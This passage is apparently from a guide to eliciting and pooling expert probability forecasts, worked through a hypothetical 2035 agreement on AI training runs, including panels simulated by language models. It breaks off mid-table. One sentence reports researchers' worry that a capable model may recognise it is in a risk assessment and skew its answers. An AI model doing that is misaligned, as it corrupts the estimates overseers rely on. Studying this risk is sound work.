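These answers all describe nearly the same beliefs, but a real expert's answers would probably differ from one method to the next. In the roulette method, people tend to spread their chips too evenly. O'Hagan asked participants in one course to predict how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw a single category for "less than 60" gave it a probability of 7.7% on average. Those who saw it split into "50 to 59" and "less than 50" gave the two parts a total of 10.4%. The sample was small, but one would expect this result if people give every category some probability. O'Hagan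 also warns that experts are tempted to arrange their chips into a pleasing shape.

Yet bins may reduce overconfidence. In a doctoral dissertation, Haran developed a related method in which people see all possible values, divided into intervals, and give a probability for each interval. He found that it reduces overconfidence and sometimes eliminates it. Spreading probability too evenly widens a distribution, so this bias may partly offset overconfidence.

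Researchers have begun to compare the formats directly. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* uses simulations and data from 1,147 people to compare asking for probabilities at fixed thresholds with asking for the values at given probabilities, as bisection does. It mainly examines how well each format measures forecasters' skill, which matters more to someone running a tournament than to a facilitator interviewing one expert.

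Whichever method she uses, the facilitator normally finishes by fitting a smooth curve to the expert's answers. She uses the curve to find a low value that the true count has a 5% chance of falling below and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. She shows the expert both values and asks why the true count is unlikely to be so extreme. The expert never stated these values, so if they look wrong, the expert should revise the answers used to fit the curve.

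### Overconfident ranges and the four-step format

Facilitators often ask directly for a range that has a 95% chance of containing the truth, but people barely distinguish 95% from "almost sure". O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow Airport, a journey that Google Maps estimated at 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" to beat. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. This was another small sample, but it suggests that people asked for a 95% range give one that feels very likely to be right.

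Such ranges are usually too narrow. According to Haran, ranges that people expect to contain the truth 90% of the time typically do so about 50% of the time. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that some ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been, given how much people knew. Someone that overconfident who answers "8 to 12 states" should have said roughly 5 to 15. Soll and Klayman also found that the size of the error varied greatly with how they asked for the range.

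Some researchers question these results. Many experiments use quiz questions, such as the length of a river, and O'Hagan points out that researchers may unconsciously choose questions with surprising answers, which would make sensible ranges miss more often than they should. Some have also objected to measuring calibration by pooling a person's answers to many different questions. But Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, also found overconfidence when they asked specialists to predict quantities in their own fields. Across three studies of 21, 24 and 34 people, epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time.

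That was still a clear improvement on earlier studies, and Speirs-Bridge and colleagues attribute some of it to a change in the questions. In the usual three-point format, the expert gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess for a range whose probability the facilitator has fixed in advance, such as 80%. In their four-step format, she chooses the range and then says how sure she is of it. For the number of states with licensing, the questions would be:

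- Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number?
- Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
- What is your best estimate?
- How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your range will contain the true number?

With four steps, the expert judges a range she has already given instead of constructing one to match a given percentage. In the two studies that compared the formats, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that overconfidence was 0.61 standard deviations lower with four steps (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the advantage could be large or close to zero.

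Suppose the expert answers 4, 20, 10 and 60%. Her "plausible" range is much narrower than the 0 to 40 she gave when the facilitator challenged her bounds, which shows how elastic the word is. Her 60% at least makes the difference visible. To compare her range with other people's, the facilitator rescales it to a common level, such as 80%. The simplest way is to stretch each side in proportion:

new lower value = best − (best − low) × 80/60 = 10 − 6 × 1.33 = 2

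new upper value = best + (high − best) × 80/60 = 10 + 10 × 1.33 ≈ 23

The 80% range is therefore about 2 to 23 states, close to the 2 to 24 that her chips imply in the roulette method.

The calculation assumes that every extra percentage point of confidence needs the same extra width, but the last few points usually need the most, because extreme values are rare and spread out. If her beliefs followed a bell curve, going from 60% to 80% would stretch the range by a factor of 1.52 rather than 1.33, giving about 1 to 25. The error grows with the size of the stretch. At 90%, the calculation gives an upper value of 25, while her chips imply 28. The calculation can also produce impossible values, such as a negative number of states, which the analyst has to correct by hand. Asking experts to widen any range they are less than, say, 70% sure of would reduce the need for stretching.

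The four-step format does not eliminate overconfidence. Hemming and colleagues used it in the Australian study and stretched the experts' ranges to 90% confidence in the same way. On 14 questions with known answers, the average expert's ranges contained the truth only 36% of the time. Proportional stretching may have left the ranges a little too narrow, but it can hardly explain so large a shortfall. A ministry that receives a range of 2 to 23 states "at 80%" from an expert with no track record should expect such ranges to miss the true value more than one time in five.

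### The probability of a single event

The agreement on training runs will either be in force on 31 December 2035 or not, so the facilitator needs one probability rather than a distribution. She can still ask for the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then the best estimate. Suppose the expert says 5%, 30% and 15%. The expert should explain each bound as she gives it. For the lower bound, she imagines that neither the US nor China will ever let foreign inspectors into its data centres. For the upper bound, she imagines that a serious accident leads both governments to negotiate within a few years.

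These bounds differ from the limits on a number of states because no outcome will show whether the range was right. The fourth question, how sure she is that the range contains the truth, therefore has no clear meaning here. Hanea and colleagues still recommend asking for bounds, to make the expert think about how she could be wrong, but they recommend using only the best estimate in later calculations. They concede that the idea that bounds improve the best estimate is a sensible intuition that has not been tested enough. Supporters of the Classical Model, a rival procedure that weights experts by their past accuracy, advise against asking for bounds on the probabilities of such events.

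The facilitator can also find her probability by comparing the event with a lottery of known odds. He or she describes two imaginary tickets that could each pay $100 in early 2036. One pays if the agreement is in force on the date, and the other pays if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. The facilitator then varies the number of red balls. The expert prefers the urn ticket with 50 red balls and the agreement ticket with two, then the urn ticket with 30 and the agreement ticket with 10. With 15, she doesn't mind which ticket she holds, so her probability is 15%.

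Both tickets pay the same sum at the same time, so the long wait does not distort her answer as it would with a simple bet. Approaching from both sides also keeps her from settling near one starting number. If she cannot choose between the tickets anywhere from 10 to 25 red balls, that range shows how vague her belief is, and the facilitator can ask what would help her decide.

This method can produce probabilities that are too low, because many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. An expert with this preference may pick the urn even when she thinks the agreement is slightly more likely than drawing a red ball. To check for this, the facilitator repeats the exercise with a ticket that pays if the agreement is *not* in force. Suppose the expert settles on 12 red balls for the first ticket and 80 for the second. Her two probabilities sum to 92% instead of 100%, so she needs to revise at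 least one of them.

The urn is also useful when an expert says "fifty-fifty", which may mean that the two outcomes are equally likely or only that she doesn't know. Dstl warns that experts who have no idea how many times out of ten something would happen may pick a number such as five or eight at random. The facilitator can ask whether she would be as happy with a ticket on a coin toss as with one on the event. Most people who say "fifty-fifty" about an agreement that requires inspections in both the United States and China would probably prefer the coin, which means they think the agreement is less than 50% likely. The facilitator can also divide the event into more outcomes. If the expert gives 50% to an agreement with inspections, 50% to one without them and 50% to no agreement at all, she is using the number to mean "don't know".

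### Probabilities near 0 and 1

An urn with 100 balls cannot represent a probability below 1%, and many of the risks that worry governments may be that unlikely. For these risks, the answer format can affect the estimate more than the expert's knowledge does.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates as part of its work on existential risks. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" and showed them ten reference events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer for extinction caused by AI was now 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause,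 the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

Many respondents probably believed that extinction was possible but very unlikely, and looked for a number to express this, so it would be a mistake to treat the lower figure as the public's true opinion and the higher one as an error. People usually think of percentages as whole numbers from 1 to 99, which makes 2% seem very low, but the same probability written as 1 in 50 looks enormous beside the chance of becoming president. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which had the larger effect. An experiment to separate them would need four groups, using either percentages or "1 in X", each with and without reference events.

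The result does not show that specialists' forecasts are equally fragile, since people who have thought about a question for years, or who work with probabilities daily, should be harder to move. In the institute's tournament, where forecasters answered in percentages, the median specialist put extinction caused by AI at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. But even a shift 1,000 times smaller than the public's would divide those answers by 600. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among the institute's topics for further research.

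Until someone finds a better method, a facilitator can ask for a small probability both as a percentage and as "1 in N", and show the expert any contradiction. If the expert says 1% and later says 1 in 5,000, the facilitator points out that 1% is 1 in 100 and asks which figure is closer to what she believes. Reference events help if they cover the whole scale evenly and don't carry much emotion. Coins and dice also have the advantage of exact probabilities.

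| Reference event | "1 in X" | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| One coin lands heads | 1 in 2 | 50% |
| Two dice both show a six | 1 in 36 | 2.8% |
| Three dice all show a six | 1 in 216 | 0.46% |
| Ten coins all land heads | 1 in 1,024 | 0.098% |
| Twenty coins all land heads | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.000095% |

The expert decides which two rows her event falls between and then narrows that range. Any such list can still anchor her answer. If the list stopped at three dice, few people would answer 1 in a million.

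Rounding causes a similar problem. Most people answer in multiples of 5%, or at best in whole percentages. This does little harm for the agreement on training runs, because 15% and 14% would lead to the same decisions. For a rare event, it can erase the forecast. The LEAP panel's 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 would become zero if rounded to the nearest whole percentage, and a true belief of 3% would become 5% if rounded to the nearest five. The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* draws on a four-year experiment in geopolitical forecasting to conclude that pressing experts for a number adds useful information, despite the complaint that precise probabilities for mass atrocities, which are also rare, overstate what forecasters know.

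Brier scores give forecasters little incentive to estimate small probabilities carefully. An expert who believes 0.1% but publishes 1% worsens her expected score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, the same penalty as for publishing 15.9% instead of 15%. The first error is far more serious for a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. If the event would cost $1 trillion, publishing 1% instead of 0.1% raises the expected loss from $1 billion to $10 billion.

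A tenfold difference in the probability of failure is hard to notice when experts give the probability of success instead. Suppose the agreement is in force and a company hides an illegal training run in one of its data centres. One expert says an inspection is 99% likely to find it, and another says 99.9%. A busy official would treat both as practically certain. When the experts are asked how likely the inspection is to miss it, they say 1% and 0.1%. Over 1,000 such inspections, the first expert expects ten hidden runs to escape and the second expects one.

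The facilitator should therefore ask for the chance of a rare failure rather than the chance of success, in the "1 in X" format if the expert finds it easier. The choice matters less for common failures, since the difference between 40% and 45% is about as easy to see as the difference between 60% and 55%. The facilitator can later subtract a 0.1% chance of failure from 100% to get the chance of success, but can't recover the 0.1% if the expert has already rounded 99.9% up to 100%.

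## Combining the estimates of a panel

Suppose the ministry interviews five experts, who give the agreement on training runs a 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% chance of being in force on 31 December 2035. The facilitator can have them discuss these numbers until they agree on one, or she can pool the numbers, which means calculating a single probability with a formula. The choice of formula makes a large difference, since common formulas give results from 10% to 17.4% for these five answers.

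### Three ways to run the discussion

Delphi, which RAND developed in the 1950s, is the oldest of the established procedures. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes its steps. Each expert reads the same briefing and sends in a probability with written reasons. The facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of the answers, including the reasons behind the outlying ones. The experts then revise their numbers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. The facilitator usually reports the mean or median of the last round.

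Delphi suits a panel that is too large or scattered to meet, or one whose junior members wouldn't contradict a senior colleague to her face. The MIT study of AI risks, for example, had panellists in 37 countries, according to IDM. But a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and the experts see each other's reasons only in summary. An expert who has misread the question can give the same estimate in every round, because nobody can ask him what he means. Answers may also converge because people move towards the average without learning anything, so the facilitator should publish the first-round answers next to the final ones.

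The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which O'Hagan helped to develop, brings a small group of experts together with a facilitator, often for a whole day. The experts review the evidence and write down their judgements privately. The facilitator then displays all the answers, the experts explain why they differ, and the group agrees on one probability or distribution. Experts who start at 2% and 50% will rarely come to believe the same thing, so the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. An expert who still believes 50% can accept that such an observer, having also heard the case for 2%, would settle on about 15%.

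SHELF suits one or two quantities that matter enough to justify a day's work. It gives the ministry an answer that the whole group has endorsed, with a record of the reasons for it. The observer is imaginary, though, so nobody can check whether the group has judged his beliefs correctly. A fluent speaker or a clumsy facilitator can shift the result, and another group might reach a different answer from the same evidence.

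IDEA is named after its stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The experts first answer alone, usually in the four-step format, and then discuss everyone's answers. Each expert then gives a second answer in private, and the facilitator pools these second answers. The experts can question each other directly, as in SHELF, but they don't have to agree, and each can revise or keep their first answer without telling the others.

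IDEA suits a long list of questions, because experts can do the individual stages in their own time and hold the discussion by video. It is probably the best fit for the ministry's panel, which has to forecast the agreement and the number of states with licensing, and answer several conditional questions. The facilitator still has to combine the experts' estimates and decide whether to weight them equally.

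### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The statistician Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The facilitator knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values: a low value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being above the truth, a median, and a high value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being below it. The experts don't need to meet or agree, though some studies let them discuss the questions first.

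The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the intervals in about those proportions. The classical model measures the mismatch as

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability she gave to interval i and sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in it. Her statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I, where N is the number of test questions. Roughly speaking, this is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. Here are three imaginary experts who each answered ten test questions:

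| Expert | True answers below the low value | Between low value and median | Between median and high value | Above the high value | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.0018 |

Expert C's overconfidence is realistic. Her 90% ranges contained the truth four times out of ten, slightly more often than the average expert's did in the Australian defence study.

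The model also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert concentrates her probability on fewer values. Her weight is her accuracy multiplied by her informativeness, except that an expert whose accuracy falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Accuracy can differ between experts by a factor of hundreds, while informativeness rarely differs by more than a few times, so nobody can get a large weight just by giving narrow ranges. If C's answers were twice as informative as A's, for example, she would still get less than 1% of their combined weight.

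Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested whether these performance weights help. They compared the weighted combination with one that counted every expert equally, and the weighted combination scored better in 32 of 33 studies. That result overstates the method's advantage, because they used the same test questions to set the weights and to score the combinations. They therefore also set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the combinations on the rest. The weighted combination then scored better in 26 of the 33 studies.

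The score behind those 26 wins multiplies accuracy by informativeness, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. On the held-back questions, the weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones but had about three-quarters of their statistical accuracy. A ministry might accept that loss to get a sharper forecast, but if it wants to know how bad things could get, it would do better with equal weights, which give wider ranges.

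Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, had objected to judging weights on the same questions used to set them. He left out one test question at a time and found that performance weights had no clear advantage on the omitted question. Cooke replied that this check is unfair to his method because removing a question that an expert answered well lowers her weight on the very question where she would help. The dispute is partly about how to divide up a small number of questions. A study with only ten questions cannot measure anyone's skill precisely. In the table, C has two more misses than B and an accuracy score less than 2% of B's.

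Weighting experts by performance doesn't always change the combined estimate much. In one study that used the classical model, 22 specialists estimated how far melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz report that, for 2050 under strong warming, the performance-weighted median was close to the equal-weight one.

For AI governance in 2035, the harder problem is finding suitable test questions. The facilitator could ask about the past, such as how many months passed between the start of talks on a particular arms control treaty and its entry into force. She could also ask about the near future, such as how many states will require licences for frontier AI at the end of next year, or how much computing power the next official survey will find in Chinese data centres. But the historical questions test memory of treaties, and the number of states requiring licences will probably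 change little in a year. Neither kind of question shows whether an expert can foresee a change in relations between Washington and Beijing nine years ahead.

The agreement is also a single event, and probabilities of events are harder to test than ranges. Suppose an expert gives 15% to each of ten unrelated events and none of them happens. A calibrated expert would see this about 20% of the time, so we could infer little about her calibration from it. The ministry could reasonably use test questions to train its experts and to identify anyone whose ranges almost never contain the truth, and give the others equal weight.

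### Five probabilities and four formulas

The most familiar formula is the mean, which is 17.4% for the five answers. The median, or middle answer, is 10%. To get the geometric mean, the facilitator multiplies the five probabilities and takes the fifth root, which also gives 10%. To get the geometric mean of odds, she converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the five odds, about 0.124, and converts it back into a probability of 0.124/1.124, or 11.1%.

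She can test each formula by pooling the matching probabilities of failure, which are 98%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 50%. Each expert's two numbers sum to 100%, so the panel's two pooled numbers should too.

| Formula | Agreement in force | Agreement not in force | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.4% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Geometric mean | 10% | 80.4% | 90.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.1% | 88.9% | 100% |

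The geometric mean fails this complement test. If the facilitator pools the experts' chances of success, she tells the ministry 10%. If she pools their chances of failure and subtracts the result from 100%, she tells it 19.6%, from the same forecasts. She can fix this by dividing the pooled chances of success (10%) and failure (80.4%) by their sum, 90.4%, so that they add up to 100%. This correction always gives the same result as the geometric mean of odds, which here is 11.1%.

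A formula that gives probabilities summing to 100% for two outcomes may not do so for three. Suppose three experts consider an agreement with inspections, an agreement without them and no agreement. The first gives these 60%, 30% and 10%, the second gives 10%, 60% and 30%, and the third gives 30%, 10% and 60%. The median for each outcome is 30%, so the medians sum to 90%. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 29.3%, for a total of 88%. The mean gives each outcome a third and always sums to 100%. With the other two formulas, the facilitator has to rescale the results to sum to 100%.

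The formulas also respond differently to extreme answers:

| Change in one answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 10% | 11.1% |
| The lowest falls from 2% to 0.01% | 17.0% | 10% | 4.1% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 25.4% | 10% | 16.2% |

A single expert who answers 0% brings the geometric mean of odds down to zero, whatever the others answer. This would be right if the expert knew of a fact that rules the agreement out, but he may only have rounded down. People's answers near zero also depend heavily on whether the facilitator asks for a percentage or for "1 in X", so the choice of format can strongly affect a panel forecast calculated this way. The arithmetic mean barely changes if an expert answers 0.01% instead of 2%, but one very high answer can raise it a good deal. Outliers in either direction have little effect on the median,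 even when the experts who gave them are well informed.

The mean forecast always has a lower, and so better, Brier score than the average of the experts' own scores, unless they all gave the same answer. This holds no matter which experts are well informed. If the agreement is not in force, the five experts' scores average 0.061 and their mean forecast scores 0.030. If it is in force, the figures are 0.713 and 0.682. The difference is about 0.03 in both cases, which is the variance of the five answers. However, the best expert may still do better than the mean.

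When a forecast has several steps, it is better to finish each expert's calculation before pooling the results. Suppose two things must both happen for the agreement to succeed. One expert gives each step 90%, the second conditional on the first, so she gives the agreement 81%. Another gives each step 10%, and therefore gives the agreement 1%. The mean of their results is 41%. If the facilitator averages each step first, she gets 50% for each and multiplies them to get 25%. Experts who are optimistic about one step are often optimistic about the next, and averaging the steps separately ignores that correlation.

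No formula is best for every purpose. The ministry should choose one before it sees the answers, so that nobody can pick the formula that gives the most convenient number. It should also publish the five answers alongside the result. For the agreement, the geometric mean of odds is a sensible choice if the experts took care over their low answers; otherwise the median is safer. An official learns much more from "11%, from answers between 2% and 50%" than from "11%".

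### Extremising

All four formulas give a result between the lowest and highest answers, but a panel can sometimes justify a probability outside that range. Suppose two experts, one on Chinese politics and one on the US Senate, both start from a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Each has separate evidence that halves the odds to 1 to 8, so each answers 11.1%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would halve the odds twice, to 1 to 16, and answer 5.9%. Every averaging formula gives 11.1%, because each answer reflects only one expert's evidence and averaging doesn't combine the effects of both.

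Extremising corrects for this by moving the pooled probability away from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 1.5 turns the panel's 11.1% into 4.2%, and a power of 2 turns it into 1.5%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) studied extremising in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. One reason it gives is that knowledge is divided among the forecasters. The other applies particularly to the mean. Probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, so an expert who should say 2% has far more room to err upwards than downwards, and random mistakes pull the average towards 50%. The median avoids this problem, so it needs less correction.

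Extremising is justified when the experts hold different evidence and haven't shared it, and when past questions show how large the correction should be. The ministry's panel meets neither condition. After an IDEA discussion, the experts have heard each other's evidence and can allow for it in their second answers. If they had all read the same dossier, they would agree mainly because the dossier was persuasive. Nor can anyone use questions about next month's elections to estimate the right correction for forecasts about treaties in 2035.

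With rare events, the usual extremising formula can even move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the two experts had started from 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and each had separate evidence that doubled the odds. Both would answer 9.5%, and someone with all the evidence would answer 17.4%. Extremising would lower their 9.5%, because the formula moves every estimate away from 50%, even though the evidence had raised both experts' estimates from 5%. Many events in AI governance have low base rates, so a facilitator should know what probability her experts started from before she extremises their answers.

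### Expert panels on AI risk

Researchers have begun to use these methods on risks from AI. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* draws on surveys of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% for a scenario in which AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams at solving problems in virology experiments. The typical specialist may not think that AI would multiply the risk by five, however, because the two medians may come from different people. To find the typical increase, a researcher should calculate the increase for each specialist and then take the median.

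Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI use a more detailed method. They divide a scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. Experts then estimate how each number would change if attackers had a more capable AI model. The team measures a model's capability by the hardest task it can solve on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.

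Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert made up to 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. The experts then met online, with superforecasters as facilitators, and answered again afterwards. According to the methodology paper, one scenario takes up to a month of part-time work.

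The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers lay further from the group's average, as someone who took the disagreement seriously might. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the one for attackers without AI, and another gave identical answers for every level of AI capability. A pooling formula will average such answers in with the rest, so someone has to read the experts' reasons first.

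To combine the answers, the team ran a simulation that repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws every number in the scenario from that expert's answers and calculates the damage. This gives the experts equal weight and pools their results only after calculating the damage from each person's answers. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI available in 2025 than without AI. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Most of the figures for AI's effect came from simulated experts.

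### Panels made of language models

Having a human panel estimate thousands of numbers costs too much, so SaferAI wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, answer as each of them. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than theirs. It also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less than a weaker one would, although SaferAI had told it that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could.

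Lorenz and Fritz automated the whole of Delphi in February 2026. In their Scalable Delphi, a language model simulates five experts who answer with reasons, another instance of the model summarises the answers anonymously, and the simulated experts revise. Many of the quantities that risk analysts need can never be observed, so the researchers tested the panels on published success rates of AI agents on hacking tasks. They hid one agent's rate and asked for an estimate based on the others. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the average of the other agents. When the researchers also hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the panels lost most of their accuracy, which suggests that their estimates had relied on background information about each agent.

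The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true success rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Giving the personas imaginary biographies also added little variety. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the exchange of summaries, the gap between personas had shrunk to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model therefore resemble one expert interviewed five times, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

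Comparisons with human panels gave mixed results. Two groups of cybersecurity experts in an earlier study differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of them. The models were a poorer substitute for experts on sea levels, where the researchers reran the 2019 ice-sheet study. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Nobody yet knows whether the people or the models are more accurate, but a ministry that relied on only one model would not see the disagreement.

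Simulated panels have the advantage of being cheap enough to run again. Both models gave oddly low answers on the size of ransom payments. The written reasons showed that most of the simulated experts had misread the question and multiplied the average payment by the share of victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. With a human panel, they would have had to question everyone again.

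The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) repeats its forecasts every week. Each of its models searches the web, chooses what to read and submits a probability with a short explanation. AIRO first put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 6%. A few weeks after its launch, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reported that the figure was less than 5%, and that AIRO's chance of a catastrophe from any cause was 8.5%. The weekly updates may explain the drop in the AI figure. Harford values AIRO's questions about smaller harms, down to a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses, because people can check those forecasts against events much sooner.

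Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report doubts from a workshop of 22 experts on such methods. Some participants worried that simulated experts are too new and have too little evidence behind them. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to estimate the dangers of AI is circular. A more capable model may recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and give answers that distort the result. Agreement with human experts doesn't show that the simulated estimates are right, since human groups disagree among themselves and nobody knows which of them is right. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so these doubts come partly from people who have built such panels.

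These forecasts are about catastrophes that have not happened and that the forecasts are meant to help prevent, so Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a forecast. For example, if experts estimate how much an AI model would help a novice hacker, researchers can give novices the model in a controlled experiment and measure the effect. A treaty forecast has fewer parts that can be tested this way, though a trial inspection of a data centre could test an expert's estimate of how often inspectors would miss a hidden training run.

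### From short questions to 2035

There is now strong evidence that AI forecasters are accurate on questions that resolve within months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they equal or beat the best humans on ForecastBench, a running comparison of forecasting accuracy, and in a tournament on Metaculus. The winners are mostly specialised systems, and he estimates that general models are about six months behind. The Forecasting Research Institute is slightly more cautious, describing the best models as approaching superforecasters' accuracy. On either account, a ministry that wants to know whether a licensing bill will pass this year can use AI forecasts, which are cheap and reasonably well tested.

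It has much less evidence to draw on for conditional questions, such as "what happens if the bill passes?" In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander interviewed thought the models had improved but still trailed the top superforecasters. The institute is now studying the problem with a computer strategy game. Unlike with a real treaty, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results.

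Forecasts about AI itself also have a poor record. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress every year. He counts among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) that year. Some experts he cites don't accept that there is a general tendency to underestimate progress. If there is, it affects governance forecasts too, because a forecaster who expects slow progress will also expect governments to feel little pressure to negotiate.

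Pooling cannot remove an error that the whole panel shares. Suppose each expert's estimate of the number of states with licensing in 2035 typically misses by 10 states. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of eight experts typically misses by 4.6 states, and the average of a hundred by 3.3. If the correlation is 0.5, the figures are 7.5 and 7.1, and adding more experts cannot bring the typical error below 7. The higher correlation is probably more realistic, because over nine years one unforeseen event, such as a war or a sudden advance in AI, could make everyone wrong in the same direction.

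Tournament results are therefore a good reason to pool estimates, since an average protects the ministry from relying on one badly mistaken person, but they don't establish that the pooled number is accurate at long range. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* raises the same objection to estimates of human extinction because, unlike most forecasts policymakers see, they don't come from a validated model or method. The essay supports putting numbers on forecasts in general, and one of its two authors advises LEAP. The objection applies less strongly to a treaty, which has some precedents. But if the ministry's panel gives the treaty 11%, the fact that all eight members agreed on how to pool their estimates adds nothing to what any of them knows about 2035.

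## Calculating the probability of success from a list of failures

The panel's 11% is the pooled answer to a single question, whether the agreement will be in force on 31 December 2035. An expert can also estimate this probability from the four failure nodes: no negotiated agreement, no ratification, failed verification, and withdrawal. She gives each failure a probability, then calculates the chance of success that those numbers imply, called the derived probability. The result depends on what each percentage is a percentage *of*, so the same four numbers can imply very different chances of success.

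### Subtracting one failure from 1

The basic step, inversion, is to subtract the probability of a failure from 1, which gives the probability of avoiding that failure. If there is a 30% chance that the key states will not ratify a negotiated agreement, there is a 70% chance that they will. The chance that the agreement succeeds is lower than 70%, because a country that ratifies may still turn inspectors away or withdraw.

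The probability that a failure won't happen is easy to confuse with the probability of success when the forecast is a tail probability, the probability that a quantity falls beyond a threshold. Suppose a diplomat sees a 15% chance that an agreement will enter into force more than ten years late. Subtracting that from 100% leaves an 85% chance of a shorter delay or none. A minister who hears "85%" may take it for the chance that the agreement will work, but the diplomat hasn't estimated that, and the 85% includes cases where the agreement enters into force on time but nobody can verify it.

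The diplomat also has to say how she treated futures in which no agreement is ever reached. If she counted them as very long delays, they are part of the 15%. If she assumed there would eventually be an agreement, the 85% applies only if there is one, and the overall chance of an agreement with a delay of ten years or less is lower than 85%.

### A chain of conditional failures

For the agreement on training runs, the expert estimates each failure on the assumption that the agreement has survived the earlier ones. She gives a 60% chance that governments never negotiate it. If they do, she gives a 30% chance that the states that matter fail to ratify. If they ratify, verification has a 35% chance of failing, and if verification works, there is a 20% chance that a major power withdraws before the end of 2035. It helps to follow 1,000 imaginary futures through the list:

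| Failure node | Futures that get this far | Chance of failing here | Futures that fail here | Futures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiated agreement | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 400 |
| No ratification | 400 | 30% | 120 | 280 |
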